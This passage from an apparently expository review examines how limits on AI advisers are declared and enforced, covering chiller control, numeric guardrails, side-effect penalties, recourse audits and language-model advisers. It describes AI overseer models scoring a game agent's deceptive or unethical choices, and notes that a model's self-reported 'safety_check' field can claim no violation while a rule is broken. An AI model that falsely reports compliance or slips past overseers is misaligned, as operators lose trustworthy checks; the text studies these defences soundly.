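The plants also changed over time. Temperature readings drifted, then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. Dirt and mineral deposits gradually reduce a chiller's efficiency, which recovers at once when someone cleans the heat exchanger. A cap on a setting is still easy to check after such a change, but the forecasts behind an outcome limit may be out of date. Luo and colleagues stress the need to adapt quickly and retrained the networks daily on all the data so far. But a day adds only about 300 records, and a month about 10,000, so the records made after a sudden recalibration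 could take a while to outweigh the older ones.

Luo and colleagues ran no ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. Each variant would have had to run for a long time to cover a fair range of weather and loads. The 9% and 13% savings therefore reflect the whole package, including the hand-written rules and the engineers' adjustments. Nobody knows how many bad settings BCOOLER would have chosen with no outcome limits, or with only half of its action limits. A simulator seems a better place to test this than a building with a clinic in it.

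### Field trials since 2025

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, concludes that evidence from working buildings has not kept pace with the algorithms. It also describes a cooling controller that learned by imitation and whose chosen actions were then corrected. This controller broke temperature limits far less often than one that relied on adjusting the reward. The result favours correcting actions over soft limits, though imitation learning may explain part of the difference.

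Strict screening can exclude much of the potential savings. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) estimates that better settings could have saved 82.1 megawatt-hours in 2023 with caps on the savings, but only 13.4 counting just the changes that pass the study's reviewer filters. Both figures are calculated from past records, not measured in a live trial.

A trial in an occupied house in Indiana shows how limits work in practice. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested two heating controllers for a month each. One used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead with a model and carries out only the first step. The other used reinforcement learning and kept adjusting its model. Compared with a constant thermostat setting, predictive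 control saved 18.1% of the heat pump's energy and reinforcement learning saved 20.9%. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, at 4.4 to 30.9% and 2.6 to 38.3% respectively.

Both controllers planned the power of the heat pump and the backup heater within fixed bounds. But the thermostat accepted only a target temperature, in steps of half a degree, so the software sent it the planned temperature rounded to the nearest step. The heat pump's own controls then determined the power, which could fall outside the bounds.

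An action limit has to apply to the command that the software sends, after any rounding. If the cap is 20.4 °C and the software checks it before rounding, a planned temperature of 20.3 °C passes, but the thermostat receives 20.5 °C. This mistake is easy to make with any declared action set.

Comfort was a soft limit for both controllers. Predictive control recalculated the penalty for discomfort every 12 hours, using a forecast of how many people would be dissatisfied, and kept the house acceptably comfortable. The reinforcement learner used a fixed penalty and kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. One month per controller in one house is too little to rank the two methods, but before this trial the researchers knew of only 43 days of peer-reviewed field tests of reinforcement learning in homes.

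### Outcome limits that no action can meet

An outcome limit can fail even with good forecasts. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) simulates a house in Brussels where a heat pump has to keep the temperature within a band that narrows when the family is home. It compares predictive control and two reinforcement-learning methods, SAC and DDPG, each with a soft and a hard version of the same limit.

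The table gives averages over 14-day test periods. One degree-hour of violation is one degree outside the band for one hour. The soft results use the heaviest of the twelve penalties in the main comparison.

| Method | Energy, soft (kWh/m²) | Energy, hard (kWh/m²) | Violation, soft (degree-hours) | Violation, hard (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive control | 2.16 | 2.30 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
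| SAC | 2.11 | 2.81 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| DDPG | 2.13 | 2.76 | 14.3 | 12.7 |

The hard limits reduced violations but never eliminated them, and they raised energy use by about 7% with predictive control and 30% or more with reinforcement learning. At times no action could satisfy the limit, because a test period could start with the house already outside the band and the house had no cooling. The weather forecasts were exact, so forecast error did not cause the violations.

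Liebeskind and colleagues therefore had to implement the hard limit as a very large penalty. During training, the reinforcement learners adjusted the penalty, increasing it while predicted violations exceeded the limit. Because the limit allowed no violations and some were unavoidable, the penalty reached its maximum in every run. Part of the extra energy use is due to the maximum the researchers chose. A real building needs a declared fallback for when violations are unavoidable, like BCOOLER's return to the old controller.

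### What a numeric guardrail guarantees

Limits on actions are easy to check. A numeric guardrail checks an AI agent's decisions before they reach the equipment or accounts the agent can change. People write the safety policy as a set of inequalities, and the agent has to express each decision as a list of numbers. The guardrail allows any list that satisfies every inequality. If a list fails, the guardrail can use projection to look for the nearest permitted one, which a separate program checks before it takes effect. Action limits can therefore seem to solve the whole problem by making wrong actions mathematically impossible, whatever the agent intended.

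If the separate checking program works and the agent can't act without passing its check, every action will conform to the written policy, even if the agent and the software that makes the correction are unreliable.

A proposal can conform to the policy and still be wrong. BCOOLER's proposals had to satisfy all 59 action limits, and the plants still broke outcome limits. The policy may also omit something, as the greenhouse declaration omits runoff, or contain a typing error. Adding an outcome limit does not guarantee the outcome, because the guardrail can prove only that the *forecast* meets the limit.

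The numbers the policy uses can also be wrong. Suppose a hospital caps a drug at 2 mg per kilogram of body weight, and someone enters a 70 kg patient's weight in pounds, as 154. The guardrail will calculate correctly from the wrong weight and permit 308 mg instead of 140 mg.

Correcting an agent's plan can cause harm that neither the original plan nor a refusal would have caused. Suppose an agent manages a bank account containing €100 and plans to transfer in €500 from savings, then pay a €500 bill. The policy caps transfers at €300 and payments at €1,000. The nearest permitted plan transfers €300 and still pays the whole bill, which leaves the account €100 overdrawn. The policy needs a joint limit on the two amounts, or a rule that the guardrail must reject a plan with linked steps as a whole rather than correct one step.

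Numeric guardrails can still reliably stop a very large dose or payment when someone has written the right cap, and an agent can't use arguments to get past it. But "mathematically impossible" applies only to breaking the written rules, and people still have to find out whether those rules prevent the harm.

### Penalties on side effects

Some researchers try to avoid listing every harmful outcome by penalising side effects in general. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues proposed in 2020, compares each action with a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing. The designer supplies several auxiliary goals, which need not be things that anyone actually wants. As Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe it, an action's score is

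R(a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(a₀)| / ΣQᵢ(a₀).

R(a) is the ordinary reward, a₀ is the baseline action, and Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could still achieve auxiliary goal i after taking action a. The weight λ determines how cautious the agent is. The idea is that an action that greatly changes what the agent could achieve on many goals probably affects something people care about.

In the greenhouse, suppose one auxiliary goal is to have as much fertiliser as possible left in store and another is to keep the air humid. If the adviser does nothing, it can score 30 on the first and 70 on the second, which add up to 100. Each extra gram of feed per litre uses up 20 points of stored fertiliser, and each degree of warming costs 2 points of humidity. With λ = 100, the adviser's score for an increase in both is

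4t + 10f − 100 × (2t + 20f)/100 = 2t − 10f.

The adviser now proposes t = 3 and no extra feed. The true value of that proposal is 12 kg, compared with 9.5 kg for the original. The penalty has protected the drains even though neither the objective nor the auxiliary goals include runoff.

This success depends on the numbers. If the grower has a full silo and a gram of feed takes only 2 points from stored fertiliser, each extra gram adds 8 to the score, and the adviser goes back to the cap. With the original values, the adviser also goes back to the cap if λ is below 50, and does nothing if λ is above 200. Weaker feed, the grower's best option, scores even worse than before because the penalty counts changes in either direction.

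The penalty also requires harder predictions than an ordinary outcome limit. BCOOLER had to forecast sensor readings 15 minutes ahead. To calculate the penalty, the adviser has to predict, for each possible action, the best result it could still achieve on every auxiliary goal from then on.

Overman and Bayati's method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, replaces these long-range predictions with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models or simple rules. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for the baseline. The method also adjusts λ after every step:

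new λ = λ + η × (loss − α).

The loss is 1 for a full violation and 0 for none, α is the violation rate the user will accept, and η controls the size of the adjustment. If both α and η are 0.1, a full violation raises λ by 0.09 and a step with no violation lowers it by 0.01. Nine steps without a violation therefore cancel one full violation, which corresponds to a violation rate of one in ten.

They prove that the average loss over the first n steps is at most

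α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n,

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight large enough to make the agent always choose the baseline. If λ̄ is 1, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.1, the second term is 0.11 after 100 steps and 0.011 after 1,000. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces, so it doesn't require a stable world.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on text-based adventure games in which some choices involve deception, theft or other ethical violations. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 model played, and five smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 models acted as overseers. These are the averages for one game, over ten runs of 100 steps:

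| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the baseline | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The rates are close to their targets, and the 15% target did not reduce the reward. A separate experiment on coding tasks also came close to its targets. In the games, however, another Sonnet model classified which choices were violations, both to calculate the loss and to pick the baseline, so the calibration can only respond to violations that this model detected.

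The overseers' scores still have to reflect what an action will do. If every overseer gives a harmful action the same score as the baseline, its penalty is zero, and no value of λ will exclude it. The proof assumes this never happens.

A guarantee about the average also differs from an action limit, which always excludes particular actions. A 5% target allows five violations in a hundred steps, and a small lie counts the same as a disaster if both have a loss of 1. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, because λ rises only after a loss occurs.

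The proof also requires a baseline action that never causes a loss. A game may have one at each step, but a chiller plant on a hot afternoon may not, because leaving its settings alone could let the building overheat.

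## What experiments show about unwanted proposals

Most experiments that count unwanted proposals come from research on recourse, because researchers can run an adviser on thousands of recorded applicants without anyone following its advice. They can immediately check each proposal against a declaration, but they can't see what would have happened if the applicant had followed it.

### Changes to features declared fixed

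The usual measure is the violation rate. Redelmeier, Jullum and colleagues (2021), in *MCCE*, define it as the average number of fixed features that a method changes per person. For N people it is

(1/N) × Σᵢ (number of fixed features j for which eᵢⱼ ≠ xᵢⱼ),

where xᵢⱼ is person i's present value of feature j and eᵢⱼ is the recommended value. With two fixed features the rate can reach 2, so it is not a percentage.

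Redelmeier and colleagues took 1,000 people with an unfavourable prediction from each of two public datasets. In Adult, which contains US census records, a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, and age and sex are fixed. In Give Me Some Credit, a model predicts whether a borrower will get into financial distress, and only age is fixed. These are the violation rates for some of the methods:

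| Method | How it finds a proposal | Adult | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCCE | Samples new values for the features that may change | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AR | Solves an integer program | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Growing Spheres | Searches at random near the person | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DiCE | Looks for several different proposals | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Wachter | Follows the gradient to a nearby profile | 1.00 | 0.87 |
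| REVISE | Searches a compressed version of the data | 1.33 | 0.97 |
| FACE (better version) | Picks another person's record | 1.40 | 0.98 |

The methods with the highest rates replace a person's whole record instead of adjusting parts of it. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, REVISE changed all ten features for everyone. FACE recommends that a person become like someone else in the data, who is rarely exactly the same age.

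MCCE, the method that Redelmeier and colleagues propose, keeps age and sex fixed and draws 50,000 combinations of the other features from the patterns among similar people. It discards the combinations that the model would reject, keeps those with the fewest changes, and picks the one closest to the person's current features. Its rate of proposals that change a fixed feature is therefore zero by construction.

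AR, the integer program by Ustun and colleagues described earlier, also has a violation rate of zero. But it needs a linear model, so here it had to use a linear approximation of a neural network. On Adult it produced proposals for only 554 of the 1,000 people, and only 139 of those proposals changed the prediction. The violation rate doesn't count missing or ineffective proposals, so even a method that proposed nothing would score zero.

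The rate also doesn't reflect the size of a change or problems with the features that may change. Raising someone's age by a month counts the same as raising it by forty years. Growing Spheres recommended a negative capital loss for one person in the Adult data, and DiCE recommended a debt ratio in the thousands for a borrower in the other dataset. An allowed range for each feature would have excluded both values.

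### When a fixed feature has to change

Software can guarantee a violation rate of zero by copying the original values back. Arefeen, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *RealAC*, let users freeze any feature and calculate the recommended value of feature j as

mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)x̂ⱼ,

where xⱼ is the present value, x̂ⱼ is the optimiser's suggestion, and mⱼ is 1 for a frozen feature and 0 otherwise. A frozen feature therefore keeps its present value whatever the optimiser suggests.

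Freezing age can produce an impossible person. Suppose the software advises a 44-year-old to keep a bank account open for two more years. If age is frozen, the recommended profile shows the account as two years older but the person as still 44. The violation rate would count the correct profile, with an age of 46, as a violation, but not this one. RealAC also has a soft penalty that favours realistic combinations of features, but it can't change a frozen age.

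Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, write such links into the declaration. In one of their datasets, each additional year at the same address must add one year to the applicant's age. Other links keep a record consistent, so that someone who becomes married stops being single. Their list of changes includes these consequences, so the change in age can be above zero even though nobody can set their age directly.

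### Proving that nothing permitted works

With the links in place, Kothari and colleagues list every profile that a person could reach. If A(x) is the declared action set for someone with profile x, the reachable set is

R(x) = {x + a : a is in A(x)}.

An integer program builds the list of reachable profiles. It finds the smallest permitted change, adds the resulting profile to the list, excludes that change and searches again until no permitted changes are left. The list can grow very fast, so the software first divides the features into groups with no links between them. If one group has four reachable combinations and another has five, it finds those nine separately and combines them into 20 profiles.

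The software then runs the lender's model on each profile. If the model predicts a refusal for every profile and the list is complete, this proves that no permitted action works. If the list is incomplete, the software abstains. This method works for any kind of model because it needs only the model's predictions.

A small example uses records of 150 borrowers with two yes-or-no features, whether the person has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both can only change from no to yes. The most accurate model refuses exactly the 42 people with a yes for both, although 15 of them repaid their loans. Their reachable set contains only their present profile, so none of them can change the decision.

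Sometimes the auditor doesn't need to query the model. Suppose 1,000 past borrowers repaid, and an applicant could reach the profiles of 150 of them. If the model wrongly refuses fewer than 15% of the borrowers who repaid, it refuses fewer than 150, so it must approve at least one of the profiles the applicant could reach.

The certificate depends on which limits the researchers declare. Kothari and colleagues declare only limits that apply to everyone, such as the direction of time, so a finding that someone has no options is hard to dispute. A finding that someone has an option is weaker, because that person may have other constraints that nobody declared. The method also requires features with a limited number of values, so the researchers had to divide continuous features into bands.

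### Forbidden proposals and missed options

Kothari and colleagues used reachable sets to audit AR and DiCE, two tools that can enforce limits on single features but not links between features. The table covers people refused by a logistic regression model, a common type of linear model. HELOC is a dataset on home-equity credit. A missed option is a case where the tool proposed nothing although a permitted action would have worked.

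| Dataset | No permitted action works | AR: forbidden proposal | AR: missed option | DiCE: forbidden proposal | DiCE: missed option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 22.2% | 41.1% | 0.0% | 34.4% | 21.0% |
| German Credit | 7.4% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 16.6% | 0.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 40.7% | 0.0% | 34.6% | 4.7% |

With other types of model, DiCE's rate of forbidden proposals went as high as 57.7%.

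On the HELOC dataset, AR gave a plan to 85.9% of refused applicants, although only 77.8% had any permitted way to change the decision. About 8% therefore received a plan when no permitted plan could work. Another 33% had a permitted option but received a forbidden plan. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, AR correctly identified the applicants who had no permitted option, but it still gave a forbidden plan to 40.7% of refused applicants.

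People may not notice forbidden proposals. When DiCE generated advice for HELOC applicants refused by a boosted decision tree model, about 27% received advice to change five or more features at once, and few readers would spot a contradiction in a list that long.

For the same model, DiCE returned no proposal for 42.7% of refused applicants, although about half of those applicants had a permitted option. Kothari and colleagues think these failures are unlikely to do harm because the software displays an error message. That seems too optimistic if a lender passes the message on as "there is nothing you can do".

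Another experiment varied the declaration while keeping the applicants and the model the same, and checked every proposal against the full set of limits. The least detailed declaration covered only fixed features, whole-number rules and valid values. With it, AR gave advice to 99.9% of refused HELOC applicants, and 95.5% received a forbidden proposal. Adding permitted directions reduced the share given advice to 85.9% and the share given a forbidden proposal to 41.1%. Adding the links changed nothing, because AR can't enforce them.

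When permitted directions were not enforced, AR very often proposed changes that broke them. Enforcing the directions necessarily stops such proposals. For DiCE, adding directions had a smaller effect, reducing forbidden proposals from 50.3% to 34.8% and raising missed options from 14.6% to 21.7%. This is good evidence that declared directions prevent many out-of-bounds proposals, although the size of the effect depends on the optimiser. Short declarations can also mislead, since under the least detailed one almost everyone appeared to have a way to change their outcome.

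### What the permitted proposal costs

A limit can only remove options, so the closest permitted proposal is never closer than the closest proposal overall. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) presents a method for finding advice that would still work if the lender switched to another model with nearly the same accuracy. One example, from the German Credit data, is a 44-year-old man who wants a loan for a new car.

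| | Present | Closest proposal | Permitted proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan (German marks) | 10,127 | 7,584 | 7,073 |
| Duration (months) | 48 | 37.09 | 34.7 |
| Age | 44 | 54.06 | 44 |
| Number of existing credits | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Registered telephone | No | No | Yes |

The permitted proposal reduces the loan by 3,054 marks instead of 2,543 and its duration by 13.3 months instead of 10.9. Both cuts are about a fifth larger, and the applicant also has to register a telephone. In return, he doesn't have to wait ten years or acquire 0.29 of a credit.

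The first proposal is "closest" only by the software's measure of distance, in which ten years of waiting is a fairly small change. The applicant would almost certainly find the permitted plan easier. Turbal and colleagues also asked for a plan with few changes, so the limit on age may not explain all of the extra reduction. One applicant can't show how large the limit's effect usually is. The smaller loan may not be enough to buy the car, and registering a telephone presumably does little to improve his ability to repay.

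The lender can change its model so that proposals within the limits require smaller changes. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) generates recourse proposals while training a model and uses them to make the model less sensitive to fixed features such as age. Changes to the other features then have more influence on the prediction. The changes needed to reach a favourable decision without altering the fixed features became 19% smaller on average.

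Choosing between existing models can also help. On HELOC, Kothari and colleagues found that a random forest left 31.3% of refused applicants with no permitted option, while boosted trees left 22.3%, although the two models predicted about equally well. A lender that checked only predictive performance would have no reason to prefer the boosted trees.

### Whether the changes resemble real ones

A permitted proposal may still be something that nobody does. Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, test for this with longitudinal data, which record the same people at two or more times. They compare the proposed change, e − x, with the changes D₁, D₂, … that people in the records went through. The score is the average distance to the s most similar ones:

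L = (1/s) × Σ ‖(e − x) − Dᵢ‖, summed over those s changes.

A change counts more when the feature rarely changes. If nobody both switched occupation and lengthened their time in the job, advice to do both scores badly, even if each change is common by itself.

A filter based on this score would reject the change of birthplace in the earlier visa example, because no student's birthplace changes over time.

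Asemota and Hooker used hospital records to train a model that predicts acute respiratory failure. They compared each patient's measurements at admission with those taken four hours later to see which features change. They then used DiCE to generate ten proposals for each of 229 patients with an unfavorable prediction. In one run DiCE could change any of 1,350 features, and in the other it could change only the 20 derived from vital signs.

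| | All features free | Only vital signs permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Features changed, on average | 30 | 5 |
| Patients who received proposals | 229 | 120 |
| Patients with at least one plausible proposal | Under a third | All 120 |

A proposal counted as plausible if its score was below the value expected for a change that happened to one patient in the training data. When every variable could be changed, about half the proposals changed something immutable, such as the patient's religion or hospital ward. Nearly three-quarters scored so high that they must have changed a feature that hardly ever varied in the records.

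The limit left 109 of the 229 patients with no proposal. The restricted run still gave more patients a plausible proposal than the free run, which did so for about a third of them, or 76. Nobody could have followed most of the proposals that the limit removed. Some of the 109 may also have had a permitted option that DiCE missed, as it did for many HELOC applicants.

Vital signs are still a poor list of actions. A doctor can't set a patient's breathing rate the way a grower sets a thermostat. Asemota and Hooker also point out that they can't tell which of the observed changes were deliberate, because the records don't show whether a change came from treatment or happened by itself. So even if a change is common, that is weak evidence that someone could make it on purpose.

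A second experiment used past changes to guide the search itself, without a declaration. It used the Adult data and simulated histories in which people aged, changed careers and sometimes gained education. When the target was an income above $50,000, an ordinary search altered an immutable feature in 84% of its proposals. The guided search never did, which is unsurprising because the simulated histories contained no such changes.

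The guidance also made the search less successful. The average share of proposals that achieved the target fell from 93% to 53%, and the share of people with no working proposal rose from 2% to 22%. With a target of $30,000, which more people in the data reach, the success rate fell only from 96% to 90%. Limits seem to reduce success most when the desired result is rare.

### Harm from permitted proposals

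None of these comparisons includes outcomes for people who acted on the advice. Suppose the hospital model treats fast breathing as a warning sign. A sedative that slowed a patient's breathing would improve the predicted outcome and could make respiratory failure more likely, yet the violation rate would be zero.

Luo and colleagues measured real outcomes in their cooling trials but never ran the controller without its limits. Overman and Bayati compared game-playing agents with and without a penalty, but they adjusted the penalty using the same violations they counted. Neither study shows whether a declaration written in advance reduces harms its author did not have in mind.

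### A test that would settle it

A decisive experiment would use the same adviser, world model and objective throughout and choose the limits at random. It would measure harm on variables that the adviser cannot see, chosen beforehand by someone other than the person who writes the declaration. Otherwise, a person who knows that the researchers will measure runoff, for example, will cap the feed.

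The experiment also needs a control for general caution, because any rule that makes an adviser do less will probably reduce harm, whether or not the rule contains useful knowledge. Suppose the greenhouse equipment can add at most 5 °C and 5 g/L of feed. One group of runs uses the grower's declaration, and a second uses only the equipment's limits. A third takes the second group's proposal and scales it back until its predicted gain matches that of the first group's proposal.

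| Group | t (°C) | f (g/L) | Predicted gain (kg) | Runoff damage (kg) | True value (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grower's declaration | 3 | 0.5 | 17 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Equipment limits only | 5 | 5 | 70 | 75 | −5 |
| Equipment limits, scaled back | 1.21 | 1.21 | 17 | 18.2 | −1.2 |

The first and third groups have the same predicted gain, but the declaration leads to less than half the damage because the grower limited feed more tightly than heat. If the two groups did equal damage, she could skip the declaration and just tell the adviser to make smaller changes.

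These results follow from the invented formulas, so a real test would need working greenhouses or a detailed simulator built by other people. Further groups could each drop one part of the declaration, such as the directions or the joint limit, to show which parts matter. Several growers should write their own declarations, because a result from one grower might reflect only how well she knows her drains. The researchers should also record how much each declaration reduces yield.

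The test would need about 430 independent trials in each group to distinguish a harm rate of 10% from one of 5%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A controller that acts every five minutes makes that many decisions in a day and a half, but those decisions are far from independent, so researchers would have to randomise whole weeks or whole greenhouses. They would also have to leave a gap after each switch for old fertiliser to drain away.

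Experiments with hospital patients could compare two declarations that doctors already consider acceptable. The unrestricted version should be tested only in simulations, because nobody should remove all the limits from an adviser to real patients. A lender could randomly assign refused applicants to advice with linked changes, advice without them, or no advice, and compare their loans, debts and working hours a year later. It should include people who ignored the advice, because leaving them out would hide the fact that some permitted plans were too hard to follow.

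## Declaring limits to a language-model adviser

The advisers in those experiments took their limits as numbers and lists. A language model works with text, so its developer can state a limit as a sentence, such as "never raise the feed by more than half a gram per litre". Whether this limit is enforced depends on the software around the model. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, starts from two designs. In one, the developer writes the rules into the prompt, the text the model receives, and asks the model to follow them. In the other, a separate program applies the rules, and the model does only what rules can't do, such as reading documents or suggesting candidates.

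### Four places for a limit

Suppose the grower replaces her optimiser with a language model, which reads the sensor data and returns a temperature change t and a feed change f. Her limits are still t between 0 and 3 °C, f between −1 and 0.5 g/L, and extra costs of at most €8 a week (2t + 8f ≤ 8). She can put these limits in one or more of four places.

| Where the limit is | What the software enforces | What the developer can only request |
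|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing | That the reply keeps to the limit |
| Output format | The reply's fields, and the words or numbers each may contain | That the values suit the situation and fit together |
| Checker outside the model | Every written limit on the fields the checker reads | That the rest of the reply, such as an explanation, keeps to the limits too |
| Optimisation program that the model writes | Every limit in the program | That the program contains the right limits |

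Stating a limit in the prompt makes a permitted reply more likely, but does not prevent the model from replying f = 5. Other text in the prompt can also conflict with the limit. If the grower pastes in a supplier's leaflet that recommends 5 g/L, the model receives the cap and the leaflet as the same kind of text and may follow either. Stating the limits in the prompt is still useful because the model should then make fewer proposals that a later check has to reject.

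An output format lists the fields of a reply and the values each may take. Software can enforce the format by blocking any continuation that would break it, much as a mask does for a learned policy, or by rejecting a finished reply that doesn't fit. If the grower's format has no field for humidity, the model can't set humidity, and if the feed field accepts only −1 to 0.5, the model can't enter 5. But a format usually limits each field separately, so a reply with t = 3 and f = 0.5 would pass even though that combination costs €10.

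A checker outside the model, like the numeric guardrail in an earlier section, can test that reply against the joint limit and find it over budget. In a pattern that Handschuh and colleagues call "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose", the rules can then admit the proposal, refuse it with a reason, or narrow it. The catalogue also requires systems to distinguish between kinds of failure, so that an unanswered call never looks like a refusal. Otherwise the grower could mistake a broken connection for advice to change nothing.

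Software outside a model can also limit which tools the model may use. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents for drug discovery, each with its own role. The software gives each agent only the tools for its role, so an agent that researches literature can't start a computationally demanding simulation of how molecules bind to a protein, regardless of its prompt. A debugging mode exposes every tool, so leaving the system in that mode removes the limit even if the prompt is unchanged. This limit also applies only to whole tools, so an agent that may run the simulation can still run it on the wrong protein.

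### A network adviser that chooses only a direction

*From Intents to Actions* (Demirel, Soldati and Wang, 2026) describes a system from the telecoms company Ericsson that combines a prompt, a format and a checker. An operator states a goal for a mobile network in words, such as maximising total throughput while giving streaming users at least 7 megabits per second whenever possible. A small language model turns the goal into a template with an objective and constraints, which an optimiser and a learned controller use to run the network. When users persistently get less than the required rate, a second small language model advises whether to change the requirement.

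This adviser has three possible answers: increase, decrease or no change. It also writes a justification, but it never proposes a number. Another component, the adaptor, works out the size of the change. If b is the requirement and x̄ is the average rate that users got, a decrease is

Δb = g × max(0, (b − x̄) − d),

where d is a shortfall too small to act on and g sets how much of the remaining gap to close. The adaptor also caps each step, keeps b between a floor and a ceiling, waits between changes, and allows only a certain number of changes per alert. The prompt describes the allowed answers and some guardrails too, but only the adaptor can enforce a limit on size.

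In an example from the paper, the requirement is 7 and the average is 6.92. With invented settings of d = 0.02 and g = 0.5, the answer "decrease" lowers the requirement by 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03, to 6.97. If the average fell to 5, the formula would give a decrease of 0.5 × 1.98 = 0.99, but a per-step cap would limit it to, for example, 0.25.

The formula also prevents some wrong answers from having any effect. For an increase, it uses x̄ − b instead of b − x̄, so if users are getting less than the requirement, an answer of "increase" leaves the requirement unchanged. In that case, the model can only relax the requirement or leave it alone.

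The published formula caps every step at the distance to the floor or the ceiling, whichever is smaller. If a programmer copied it, a requirement that starts at its ceiling could not be lowered, because its distance to the ceiling is zero. The working software presumably uses only the distance to the limit the requirement is moving toward.

The number that this adviser adjusts is itself an outcome limit, which the rest of the system tries to meet. In a simulation, total throughput rose by 4.79% once the adviser began to relax the requirement. Demirel and colleagues explain that the network then gives less capacity to users with poor reception and more to users with better reception. That may be a sensible trade, and the operator did say "whenever possible". But the adviser's changes raise the main objective by weakening a commitment to some users, so the floor is very important. In the published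 algorithm, the allowance of changes resets with each alert. If reception keeps getting worse over many alerts, only the floor stops the requirement from falling too.

The 4.79% figure comes from comparing a flexible requirement with a rigid one. The adaptor's guardrails were in place throughout, so the figure measures the gain from flexibility and can't be used to judge what the guardrails prevented. Testing the guardrails would require letting the model choose the size of the change itself. Demirel and colleagues list a helpful measure for evaluating the system, the percentage of updates that the guardrails cut back. If that percentage is close to zero, the guardrails rarely change anything.

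### A valid format with the wrong content

Demirel and colleagues measured how little a valid format guarantees in the same system. They tested the model that turns goals into templates, both before and after fine-tuning (extra training on examples of the task).

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Template fits the format | 100% | 100% |
| Objectives correct | 45% | 100% |
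| Constraints correct | 21.5% | 98% |
| Whole template correct | 11.3% | 98% |

Before fine-tuning, a format check would have accepted every template, although nearly nine in ten did not exactly match the expected one. Some of these mismatches may have been harmless, but most of the templates had errors in their constraints, which are the operator's limits.

Fine-tuning fixed most of this, but one template in fifty still had an error. The adaptor can't catch such an error because it takes the requirement from the template. If the operator asks for 7 megabits per second and the template contains 0.7, the adaptor will keep its steps small around the wrong number.

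### A traffic-signal adviser with a filter and a fallback

*LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (Shi, 2026) describes an adviser for a single crossroads. A forecasting network predicts the queues over the next minute, and a simple controller picks the direction with the most predicted demand. A language model reviews that choice when queues grow sharply or two directions have nearly equal demand.

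The model's reply passes through two checks:

1. The reply must fit a format, with fields for the recommended action, its duration, a diagnosis, a risk flag and an explanation. If it doesn't fit, the system discards it and uses the simple controller's choice.
2. A safety filter tests the recommendation against the signal rules. A green light lasts between 10 and 45 seconds, a yellow light lasts 3, and pedestrians and emergency vehicles have their own rules. If the recommendation breaks a rule, the filter moves it to the nearest permitted action or uses the simple controller's choice.

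In Shi's example, the north–south light has been green for 25 seconds and the model recommends 10 more, for a total of 35, which is within the limit. If the model had recommended 30 more, the total would have been 55, and the filter could have cut the extension to 20 seconds.

The format also includes a field called "safety_check", in which the model reports whether it found a violation. A reply can contain "No constraint violation detected" and fit the format while recommending a green light of 55 seconds. The field may help a human reader follow the model's reasoning, but only the filter enforces the limits.

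The fallback also has to pass the filter, even though it involves no language model. As Shi describes it, the simple controller extends the green light whenever the same direction still has the most demand, with no maximum green time. On a busy main road, it could keep the side street waiting indefinitely.

The paper includes the right kind of test, which removes only the safety filter. It reports a violation rate of 4.8% without the filter and 0% with it, but the figures in its results section are placeholders. The section calls them illustrative and says that actual simulation outputs should replace them. They are therefore not evidence of how often the model breaks the rules or how well the adviser manages traffic. The abstract misleadingly presents the improvements as findings.

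### When the model writes the limits

A language model can also turn a problem described in words into an optimisation program, which a solver then solves. The solver keeps to the program's limits exactly, so the safety of its plans depends on whether the model wrote the right limits.

In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave the same 484 planning problems to thirteen language models. Each of the 6,292 results consisted of a mathematical model and its code. Experts compared each result with a correct version and found errors in 2,084, about a third. Of all the results, 571 (9%) had errors in the constraints.

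Researchers usually test such programs by comparing the best value the solver finds with the known answer. By that test, 4,788 programs were right. But 580 of these, or 12%, still contained an error. The rate varied widely between models:

| Model | Programs with the right optimal value | Share of those with an error | Constraint errors in all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.2% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
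| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 85.5% | 5.1% | 4.1% |
| SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 20.4% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-32b | 70.9% | 24.5% | 3.9% |
| ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B | 73.1% | 31.1% | 33.7% |

SIRL, a small model fine-tuned for this kind of work, found the right value more often than any of the other twelve models, and anyone choosing a model by its score on the usual test would have picked it. But a fifth of its apparently correct programs were wrong.

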